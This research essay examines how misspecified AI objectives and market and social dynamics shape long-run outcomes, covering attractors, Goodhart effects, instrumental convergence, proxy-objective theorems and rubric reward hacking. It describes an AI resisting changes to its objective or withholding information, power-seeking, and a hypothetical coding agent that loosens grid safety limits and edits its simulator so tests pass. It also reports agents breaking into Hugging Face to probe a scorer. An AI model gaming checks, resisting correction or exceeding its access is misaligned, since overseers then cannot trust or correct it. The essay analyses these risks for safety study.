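# How the goals of advanced AI and the dynamics of economy and society shape long-run outcomes

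## Attractors, equilibria and misspecified objectives: the ideas needed

The long-run effects of advanced artificial intelligence depend on what AI systems try to achieve and on how the economy and society around them respond. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. Some start from the systems' goals. In a standard version of this view, Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that people will have strong incentives to build AI systems that plan and act in the world, that some of those systems will have faulty goals, and that a capable system with a faulty goal has reason to gain power over the people who might stop it. He put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5% and raised it to more than 10% a year later, while calling the estimate highly unstable.

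Others start from the surrounding forces. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, point out that without coordination, every actor must spend part of its resources on staying militarily and economically competitive, whatever it would rather do with them, or rivals will overtake it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of more recent scenarios, describes a group of them in which humans gradually lose influence over social systems, with no single moment of takeover.

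Suppose a very capable AI system pursues a slightly wrong goal inside a market society. Either the goal or the forces around it could determine where that society ends up, and which one matters more affects what people should do. If it is the goal, the work lies mainly in designing AI systems. If it is the surrounding forces, a society could get the design right and still end up somewhere bad, so the work lies more in competition, law and institutions. The terms for discussing this come from mathematics, economics and AI safety, and the same word can mean different things in each field.

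### Attractors and tipping points

Take a single quantity x, the share of firms in some industry that let AI systems do their purchasing. It runs from 0 (no firm does) to 1 (all do). Suppose that it changes over time according to the rule

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.4).

The left-hand side is the rate at which x changes. It is positive when the share is growing and negative when it is shrinking. At x = 0.2 the right-hand side equals 0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.032, so the share falls toward 0. At x = 0.7 the right-hand side equals 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063, so the share climbs toward 1. The rate is zero at x = 0, x = 0.4 and x = 1.

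All of these values are equilibria, meaning states that the system stays in unless something disturbs it, but only 0 and 1 are attractors. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system moves toward from a range of starting points and returns to after small disturbances. If a few firms give up AI purchasing and x slips from 1 to 0.95, it climbs back to 1. But if x starts at 0.4, a rise to 0.41 is enough to make it drift up to 1, and a fall to 0.39 is enough to make it drift down to 0. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the system ends up there. The basin of 0 is everything below 0.4 and the basin of 1 is everything above, so two otherwise identical industries that start at 0.38 and 0.42 end up at 0 and 1 respectively.

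The number 0.4 represents whatever makes switching unattractive while few others have switched, such as suppliers who refuse to deal with a machine. We can replace it with a variable, a. As a shrinks, so does the basin of 0, and at a = 0 the attractor at 0 loses its stability. When a is negative, even a few adopters are enough to lead the whole industry to switch. So a = 0 is a tipping point, meaning a value of some condition at which an attractor disappears or loses stability, so that a small change in the condition leads to a large shift.

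Tipping points are awkward in practice for a couple of reasons. An observer who watches only x gets little warning. An industry that rests at 0 looks much the same with a = 0.05 as with a = 0.4, except that small disturbances die away more slowly. And the shift does not undo itself. Once the industry has reached 1, putting a back to 0.4 leaves it there, because 1 remains an attractor for every a below 1. (A shock that pushes x across 0.4 is a different sort of event. It moves the state of the industry and leaves the attractors where they were.)

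### The equilibrium of a game

An equation of this kind leaves out why any firm would switch. Game theory supplies the reasons, and it uses "equilibrium" in a second sense, to mean a set of choices where no actor can gain by changing only its own. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game whose equilibrium is bad for every player.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) describes an imaginary evening in San Francisco that fits the pattern. Competing AI reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings to secure as many seats as possible for their own users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty. The table below reduces the story to two reservation systems, A and B, with invented payoffs (A's listed first).

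| | B books honestly | B makes phantom bookings |
|---|---|---|
| A books honestly | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A makes phantom bookings | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better with phantom bookings whether B books honestly (4 rather than 3) or also makes phantom bookings (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both make phantom bookings and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had booked honestly.

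The harm here comes from the systems' goals as well as from the competition between them. Changing those goals would remove the dilemma if every system changed, but would achieve little if only one did. If A alone gave up phantom bookings on principle, it would get 0, and its users would presumably leave for B. If both systems instead counted the other's users as heavily as their own, each cell would be worth its total (6, 4, 4 or 2) to both of them, and honest booking would be the better choice whatever the other did.

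To model how play in such a game changes over time, we need to add a rule for how players adjust. In a common rule borrowed from evolutionary biology, the share x of players who use an option changes at the rate x(1 − x) multiplied by that option's advantage over the alternative. In the booking game, phantom booking always has an advantage of exactly 1. In a large population of booking systems that meet in pairs, dx/dt is therefore x(1 − x), and the share of phantom bookers rises toward 1 from any starting point above 0. In the purchasing example, the advantage is x − 0.4, so switching is better only once more than two-fifths of firms have switched. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, and the starting share determines which one occurs.

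### What writers mean by "attractor"

The literature on AI and the long run uses "attractor" in three ways. Some authors mean a stable point of a set of equations, as in the purchasing example. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) models human cognition, data quality and AI capability as quantities that affect one another. With moderate reliance on AI and active correction, they settle at a tolerable fixed point. Beyond certain critical levels, and with too little correction, human cognition and data quality decline and the system moves toward a stable state of low diversity. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), by contrast, society moves toward higher values of a function that scores coexistence. Under a stated condition on the coefficients, that function has a single peak, so every starting point leads to the same place. The proof does not show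 whether any real society meets the condition.

Elsewhere, "attractor" or a related word such as "basin" refers to the equilibrium of a game. Trivedi and colleagues, for example, use "equilibrium basin" for the state into which people, institutions and AI systems jointly settle. Incentives hold such a state in place because no actor gains by leaving alone, though all of them might be better off if they left together through a law or an agreement.

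In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill define a persistent state as a set of possible world states such that, once the world enters it, the expected time it stays there is extremely long. Their clearest example is human extinction. Another is a world ruled by an AI system that can copy itself indefinitely and so never dies. Their 2019 draft used the term "attractor states", but "persistent state" is the better name because the definition doesn't require the world to move toward such a state. An asteroid, for example, could cause human extinction even if no social force was pushing the world toward it.

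These differences matter because an argument that shifts from one meaning to another can seem stronger than it is. Showing that no firm would abandon a practice alone identifies an equilibrium of a game, but it takes a separate argument to show that the practice will outlast the next change in the law, let alone the next million years. A society also need not settle into any lasting state, just as biological evolution has continued for billions of years without settling. Christian Tarsney's *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* raises the possibility that human societies behave chaotically, so that differences too small to measure grow into very large ones. If that holds for the features that govern the far future, attempts to steer it predictably may be hopeless.

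### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

An objective is the quantity that an AI system, a firm or another actor works to increase, because its makers built it to or someone rewards it for doing so. Designers can rarely write down everything that people want, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. A misspecified objective leaves out or distorts part of what its designers or the affected people want. Nearly every objective is misspecified to some degree by this definition, so the question is how much harm these omissions and distortions cause.

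Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes two cases. In the first, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In the second, researchers wanted a system to stack a red toy brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for how high the top of the red brick was when the system let go. The system learned to turn the red brick on end and let it fall.

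A system can also go wrong when its designers chose a sensible reward. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys and, in the process, also learned to collect keys. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the goal a system learns can differ from the objective its designers gave it. An outside observer may struggle to tell whether the fault lies in the objective or in the learned goal.

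Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its aim once someone optimises it hard. Suppose a call centre manager notices that the most helpful staff close the most calls per hour, and starts paying a bonus for each closed call. Staff begin cutting off callers with difficult problems, so they close more calls but solve fewer problems. The high count had been a result of good work, not a cause of it, so staff could raise it without helping callers. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the most important Goodhart effects all arise this way, when those being measured respond to the measurement. That may be too strong, because the example of the agent with the bucket didn't depend on anyone reacting, and mathematical work on incomplete objectives also finds serious damage with only one optimiser in the model.

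### Intelligence, final goals and useful means

The agent in the tomato example is easy to correct, but much of the worry about misspecified objectives concerns systems that could out-plan their designers. This worry draws on two theses that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent values for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He excludes richer notions of reason on which a fully rational being would also see what is worth wanting. In his sense of the word, an immensely intelligent system might care only about the number of paperclips or the digits of pi. He allows minor exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory for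 a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are logically possible, not which goals real builders are likely to produce.

Critics doubt that the separation holds in minds that evolution or training actually produces. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs, so evolved intelligence comes with values. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) presents test data as a sign that general ability brings common sense with it. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis. Evidence about typical minds cannot refute a claim about possible ones, though it can make that claim less important.

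The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists. More resources can be useful even for a modest goal. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using materials to check that it has made 32, if it gave up nothing to get them.

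Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that something would be useful to an agent, that the agent will actually pursue it, and that the agent will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. He objects that the usual arguments do not establish the third. Money would help him with many of his goals, he notes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much unless an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because in other situations one often cannot rank the agent's options by power without knowing its final goals.

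Bostrom himself accepts that competition weakens the prediction further. His argument for unlimited acquisition is clearest for a system without serious rivals. Agents that face others of similar strength may not benefit from it, and he concedes that strategic considerations complicate their reasons for acquiring resources in ways nobody yet fully understands. A market society with many AI systems is such a case.

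### How a goal can matter

A system's goal can determine the long-run outcome, most clearly when that system rules without rivals. Greaves and MacAskill say the value of such a world would depend in considerable part on the ruling system's goals. In terms of the purchasing curve, the goal then determines where the attractors lie, and the habits and markets of the old society contribute rather little.

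A goal can also change the speed of a process already under way. Multiplying the right-hand side of the equation by ten leaves the attractors at 0 and 1 and the boundary at 0.4, but the industry reaches an attractor in a tenth of the time. Clarke and Whittlestone describe something similar in science, where AI might bring forward breakthroughs that human researchers would eventually have made, including dangerous ones, while governance falls further behind. Speed alone can change the outcome, because people may run out of time to intervene. For example, a reform that takes five years would come too late if the process took two years instead of twenty.

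Finally, a goal can change what other actors choose. Trivedi and colleagues describe the arrival of a powerful optimiser in a social system as an intervention that changes everyone else's payoffs, and they think its timing and scale may decide which basin the society falls into. For example, an AI purchasing system whose only objective is low prices might find that it gets better terms from firms that have also automated, and start to favour them. Switching would then pay once a fifth of firms had switched, so the boundary would move from 0.4 to 0.2. An industry at 0.3, which had been heading back to 0, would now head for 1.

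## An optimiser told only part of what people want

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a flawed goal in the simplest setting, a model world with one person, one AI system and limited resources. It has no markets, rival systems or social habits, so whatever goes wrong comes from the objective and from scarcity. They wanted to know when an AI that pursues only some of what a person values will leave that person worse off than before.

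### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s1 to sL, one for each feature that the person cares about. The person's utility U rises with each feature. Resources are limited. A constraint function C, which also rises with each feature, measures how much a state demands of them, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. When C(s) = 0, nobody can raise one feature without lowering another. Each feature also has a floor below which it cannot fall.

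The AI receives a proxy objective that rises with J of the L features (J < L) and ignores the rest. The AI changes the world gradually and, over time, pushes the proxy as high as it will go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about its methods. It is indifferent to the missing features rather than hostile to them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system, software that chooses which posts or videos people see. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's objective. If these two start at 1 and the others at 7, the total starts at 16. Shifting resources toward the listed pair first raises the total to 20, when all four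 features stand at 5. But the system keeps shifting resources and, if no feature can fall below 0, ends with about 7.1 for each listed feature and 0 for the others, a total of 14.1. The researchers found the same pattern of early gains and eventual loss for every pair of features that the designers could have listed.

### Two goods and ten units

A total of 14.1 is worse than 16, but not catastrophic. A smaller example shows when the loss stays modest and when it can grow without limit. Two goods share 10 units of some resource, and the AI's objective counts only the first good. The table gives the person's true utility for several splits under two formulas, ln(s1) + ln(s2), where ln is the natural logarithm, and √s1 + √s2.

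| Split (s1, s2) | Utility with logarithms | Utility with square roots |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 3.22 | 4.47 |
| (9, 1) | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| (9.99, 0.01) | −2.30 | 3.26 |
| approaching (10, 0) | falls without limit | 3.16 |

With logarithms, the person loses about 0.69 in utility every time the AI halves the second good, however little of it was left. Cutting it from 0.01 to 0.005 frees 0.005 units for the first good, which adds back only about 0.0005. That still raises the AI's objective, so the AI has no reason to stop. With square roots, the AI behaves the same way, but the person's utility falls no lower than 3.16, out of a possible 4.47.

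The size of the harm therefore depends on whether people can live without the omitted good. The logarithm suits a good like drinking water, which no amount of the other good can replace, and the square root suits one that people would miss but could survive without. If the two goods were perfect substitutes, so that utility was s1 + s2, leaving one out would do no harm.

Designers will probably remember some essentials, but they may leave out others, because people tend not to mention what they have never had to do without. For example, few instructions to a factory manager say to leave enough oxygen in the air.

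### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises the example under two conditions. First, for any utility level u, the possible states worth at least u must form a compact set (one that is bounded and includes its edges). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Second, the lowest possible value of at least one omitted feature must be low enough. If both hold, an AI pursuing any continuous proxy that rises with each listed feature will eventually drive true utility below u. If its proxy score converges to the maximum, utility then stays below u.

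The proof starts from the states worth at least u to the person. These form a compact set, so one of them, s*, has the highest proxy score. Slightly reducing an omitted feature of s* and using the freed resources to raise a listed one produces a state with a higher score, because the proxy includes only the gain. That state must be worth less than u, since s* has the highest score of any state worth u or more. The same is true of every state that scores higher than s*, and an AI that pushes its score toward the maximum will eventually reach one. At the limit of what resources allow, each further gain on a listed feature requires reducing an unlisted one.

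The compactness condition is fairly ordinary. Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy it under some technical assumptions, and where it fails Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy that an AI could pursue forever without the person's utility staying below u. The floor is more demanding. A lower u may require a lower floor, so the theorem predicts unlimited harm only where an omitted feature can get worse without limit. In the square-root example, the floor at zero is what stops the loss. (The logarithmic example fits the theorem if one measures each good by its logarithm, which has no floor.)

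The theorem also concerns the long run, so it gives no date by which the harm must arrive. A weak optimiser that got stuck at (6, 4) would do the person little damage. Capability is dangerous here because a better optimiser with the same incomplete objective gets further past the point where its work was useful.

### Holding things still, or changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is for the AI to leave every unlisted feature unchanged. If the proxy also weights the listed features as the person does, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. Suppose the split in the two-good world is (2, 4) and 4 of the 10 units are unused. An AI that may not change the second good can put the unused units into the first and reach (6, 4). With logarithmic utility, this raises the total from 2.08 to 3.18, just short of the maximum of 3.22. If all 10 units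 were already in use, the AI could not improve on the starting split.

The AI has to protect a presumably long list of features that nobody has written down. Researchers have tried to get around this difficulty by penalising an AI for changing the world in general. But a useful AI has to change something, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect robust versions of this idea to remain hard to build.

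Their other remedy is to let the person update the objective while the AI is running. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and then keeps the objective, replaces it or turns the AI off. Without further assumptions, this guarantees nothing, because between two checks the AI could wreck a feature the objective leaves out for a tiny gain on one it includes. The only safe policy in the worst case is therefore to switch the AI off immediately.

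The guarantee needs several further conditions:

- The AI must be efficient, in the sense that it lowers an unlisted feature only to free resources for a listed one.
- The person must list the J features that currently matter most, judged by how much utility each one yields per unit of the scarce resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this quantity a feature's sensitivity and define it as (∂U/∂si) ÷ (∂C/∂si).
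- The AI must not move the world far between checks.
- It must not hinder the person from changing its objective.

In the two-good world with logarithmic utility, a good's sensitivity is 1 divided by its amount. At (2, 8) the sensitivities are 0.5 for the first good and 0.125 for the second, so the person lists the first. If the AI shifts one unit between checks, it passes through (3, 7) and (4, 6) to (5, 5), where the sensitivities are equal and the person can turn it off. If it shifts seven units before the first check, it lands on (9, 1), and utility has already dropped from 2.77 to 2.20.

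Updating alone guarantees improvement but not the best outcome. To reach the best outcome, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two remedies. At each check, the person lists only the most sensitive feature and the least sensitive one, and the AI holds everything else fixed. The world then converges to the state the person likes best, provided the assumptions of both remedies hold.

Updating also requires the person to see the whole state and to know what matters most in it. But designers often leave a feature out because they can't measure it well. In the recommender example, community well-being is the hardest of the four features to measure, and a designer who can't tell that it has fallen won't know to add it to the list. The model also leaves out anyone who profits from keeping the objective as it is. A company that makes its money from the listed features might see the problem and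 still be slow to fix it, and it might lose business to competitors if it tried.

### Contracts leave things out too

People gave each other incomplete instructions long before AI. A contract to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't mention rotten peas, but nobody thinks the buyer has to pay for them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use such contracts to think about AI objectives. Economists would describe both as principal–agent problems, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose aims may differ. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a work of legal scholarship, discusses the Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model in these terms. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which examines how much a safe objective would have to specify, makes the same connection.

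Contracts are incomplete for reasons that mostly also apply to AI reward functions. The parties cannot foresee everything, and drafting takes effort. Courts cannot verify some conditions, much as engineers cannot implement some rewards with known techniques. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate or to let a court fill it once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, rather than a sign of careless engineering.

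They take their central example from earlier work on AI accidents. A robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase doesn't affect its reward. A human worker who is paid per box would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention vases. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract, and she and her employer can roughly predict what those terms are. If she broke the vase, a court might make her pay for it, her employer might fire her, other people might hear of it, and she would probably feel ashamed.

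These implied terms also change with the situation. If the boxes held medical supplies for trauma patients, most people would want the worker to rush past and let the vase fall, unless perhaps the vase was sacred. A fixed rule against breaking vases, or against disturbing the room, would be wrong in some of these cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want an AI that can work out, as the worker does, what the people around it would condemn in each situation, rather than one with a community's norms written into it.

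Part of this looks more feasible for an AI than it did in 2018, because language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people praise, blame and sue one another, and they can often predict what people would object to. It is harder to make those predictions affect what the AI does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that fines and lost wages seem difficult to transfer to an AI. Their alternative is something like an artificial conscience, which assigns a loss to any action that the AI expects a community to judge wrongful.

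But that expected judgement is also a proxy, and an AI that optimises hard for it may find actions that the predictor wrongly approves. Law and custom fill gaps reasonably well for a worker who carries boxes, partly because she isn't searching through thousands of ways to break the vase without blame. They arguably work less well against a large company with good lawyers, and a capable AI may resemble the company more than the worker.

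When new facts make a contract obsolete, the principal usually has to pay the agent to accept a new one, and the old terms determine the agent's bargaining position. A capable AI that pursues its original objective could likewise have reason to resist a new one, or to withhold information that would lead people to change it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers choose an original objective that is easy to change later. An AI that is uncertain about its true objective may also accept correction, because it provides information about that objective. The analogy with contracts supports Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, but also shows why their condition that the AI must not interfere could be hard to meet.

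Contract theory also suggests rewarding the measurable task less, a remedy that the model leaves out. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives for a measurable task can draw effort away from tasks that nobody can measure. A school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, because test scores don't capture everything good teaching does. For an AI, this would mean limiting how hard it optimises the proxy.

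### Over-optimisation measured in language models

For questions without a single checkable answer, developers now train language models using a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good response should meet. The rubric is rather like a contract, and a second model acts as the court, deciding which criteria each response satisfies. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model being trained to raise its score.

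Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how reliable such scores are. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on medical and scientific questions. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that makes many mistakes, and in others the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the responses, but its grades were not used in training.

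With the cheap judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the model had just started to get credit for and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. For example, the model got credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion or for mentioning roughly the right topic. With the better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

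These errors came from the judge. To see what the rubric itself had left out, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from the medical model trained with the better judge with those from the original, untrained model. The panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them.

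| Quality (scale of 1 to 7) | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is the same as in the two-good example. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and less than 9% to errors and other faults it should avoid. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. The trained model wrote longer responses with more claims, including more false ones.

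The evidence is limited in that the panel consists of language models, although its grades agree with those of human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each set-up only once, and their explanation of the cause rests on correlations. The damage looks more like the square-root case than the logarithmic one. Overall quality fell by about one point out of a possible six, and nothing in the experiment was essential to anyone's survival.

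Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, traced the decline more closely. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it every 20 steps on a separate set of medical questions, using both the training judge and a stronger one that cost about 20 times as much. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell further, by about 22 points from its peak. If the training judge had merely been too generous by a constant amount, the gap between the two scores would not have widened.

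Yang and colleagues also tried ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying any one of them with a stock phrase. In science, ignoring half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. That isn't surprising, since randomly ignoring listed criteria doesn't add the missing ones.

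Developers routinely limit optimisation, as contract theory would suggest, by setting a budget for how far training may move a model's responses from those of the original. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how large this budget should be when the proxy comes from M comparisons between pairs of responses. They report that Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that true reward rose with the square root of the distance K (measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions) before it flattened or fell.

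In a simplified mathematical model, Aouad and colleagues show that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the distance optimisation moves the model. Past a distance of about log M, further optimisation yields no more real improvement, because the data contain no more information about what people prefer. They then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human preferences. The predicted dependence on M fitted the best gains closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, although a plain logarithm did almost as well at 0.990. If the formula holds, doubling the achievable gain would take something like a trillion comparisons instead of a thousand, so adding data is an inefficient way to make a proxy safer to optimise.

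These proxies went wrong because of too little data rather than a missing feature, so better coverage and more data are separate needs. Updating the proxy during training can help with both. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports a test in which researchers repeatedly retrained a proxy to match the scores of a stronger expert model. Each update brought the proxy back into line, but within 200 steps the model in training had over-optimised the new version as well. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments held up considerably better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy works only if the model doesn't move too far between checks, and with scores alone it did.

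## How much a safe objective would have to say

The obvious way to repair an incomplete objective is to write a fuller one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy tried to work out how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable AI can safely pursue it. Their objective may cover everything a person cares about, however crudely, whereas the one given to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's AI left out whole features.

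Their answer covers what they call consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes and ignore how the AI brought them about. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. They also leave every possible method open. (Training an AI to imitate human actions scores the actions themselves, so the result doesn't apply to it.)

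### Random behaviour and random goals

In the model, a policy π is a way for the AI to behave, and an outcome o is a complete history of what happens. The environment ρ\* fixes the probability of each outcome under each policy. The true reward r\*(o) is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how much the designer likes outcome o. The AI knows ρ\* exactly, but it picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward r̂(o) instead of the highest expected true reward. V̂ is the expected true reward of the policy it picks.

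Marklund and colleagues compare V̂ with two benchmarks. The contemporary value, V0, is the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. The primordial value, V̄, is the best average true reward from an AI that knows its environment perfectly but maximises a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants.

The two kinds of ignorance should not be equally harmful. If the makers of a humanoid robot fill its neural network with random numbers and switch it on, it falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images would do everything in its power to get high-scoring images, and a world arranged to suit a random function probably has no room for people. Random actions rarely combine to produce a large effect, whereas a competent agent chooses actions that work together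 towards its objective. So V̄ should be close to zero, with V0 well above it.

The safety threshold, V†, is at least V̄ + σ̄/2 and at most V0, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the unrelated goal. Any performance below V† counts as a catastrophe, so the term covers much more than extinction.

The theorem assumes a gap between the benchmarks. This assumption fits a machine that starts with no influence over anything, but it fits an autopilot in mid-flight poorly, because random steering would crash the plane. V0 would then be low too, which might leave no room for a threshold, and without one the theorem would not apply.

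Marklund and colleagues imagine a less exotic case than the robot, in which a coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software. Random edits would do little damage, since nobody would accept them. Suppose the agent's proxy rewards it for having few outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and edits the simulator so that the code still passes, which raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The utility could forbid this trick once somebody noticed it, but nobody can list all the others in advance.

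A harmful but limited case of this general kind occurred in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research nonprofit METR, that the attack seemed to be mainly about learning how the test's scorer worked. The attack wound down within days as the agents' runs ended.

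### The theorem

Marklund and colleagues measure how many bits of information a proxy carries about the true reward, which is their mutual information I(r\*; r̂). One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A designer's k-bit message to the AI, whether code, ratings or written rules, can convey at most k bits, so the message must be at least I(r\*; r̂) bits long.

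The theorem also needs a measure of how far an outcome is within reach. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an AI that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over all the environments that the designer thinks possible. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Theorem 1 states that if the AI's performance V̂ reaches the threshold V†, and some independence assumptions hold, then

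I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability a and one that does so with probability b:

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Loosely, this quantity is the information needed to make an event happen with probability a when it would happen by chance with probability b. It is zero when a = b and grows as b shrinks.

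### Why the bits multiply

The proof is easiest to follow in a toy world where every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose a woman sends a friend to a distant forest to pick mushrooms. There are billions of species, one in a thousand is edible, and a mushroom's appearance doesn't show whether it is. Neither of them knows what grows in the forest, and each species has a one-in-a-million chance of growing there. She gives him a ranking of all the species. He searches the forest thoroughly and brings back the highest-ranked species he finds.

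If she ranks the species at random, he brings back an edible mushroom one time in a thousand, which is the primordial value. The toy model assumes that a friend who wandered without a list would do less harm, because he would most likely come home with nothing. Putting one edible species at the top of the list hardly helps, because it almost certainly doesn't grow where he is looking.

The proof sorts the species at random into L = 1/p groups, a million here, and then picks one group at random to grow in the forest. The friend will bring home that group's leader, its highest-ranked species. The woman doesn't know which group will be picked. For the mushroom to be edible half the time, half of the million leaders must be edible on average, whereas only one in a thousand would be edible by chance.

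Raising the leader of group i from the lucky chance, b, to a better chance Vi takes at least D(Vi ‖ b) bits. Species are independent, so what her ranking conveys about one group doesn't help with another, and the bits add up over the groups. D is convex, so spreading success evenly over the groups takes the fewest bits to reach a given average. The total is therefore at least L × D(V̂ ‖ b), as in the theorem. The general proof also has to handle negative rewards, which the extra σ̄/2 covers.

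### Half a megabyte

With a threshold of 0.5 and a primordial term (V̄ + σ̄/2) of 0.001, D is 0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999), or about 4 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the proxy must carry about 4 million bits, roughly half a megabyte. The table keeps the threshold at 0.5 and shows how the minimum changes with the other two inputs.

| Primordial term | Attainability 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
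|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92 bytes | 92 kilobytes | 92 megabytes |
| 0.001 | 498 bytes | 498 kilobytes | 498 megabytes |
| 0.000001 | 1.1 kilobytes | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |

Half a megabyte, about the text of a novel, is a lot of information if it has to come from people choosing between pairs of responses, since each choice conveys at most one bit. The designer would need at least 4 million choices, and the largest proxies that Aouad and colleagues trained used 300,000. Half a megabyte is also only a lower bound, because the theorem rules out smaller objectives in such a world but doesn't show that one of this size would be safe.

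Marklund and colleagues use much larger numbers to argue that specifying a safe objective is "prohibitive". For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole future history of prompts, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. Any single history is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would need to cover perhaps millions or billions of them, which would take millions or billions of terabytes.

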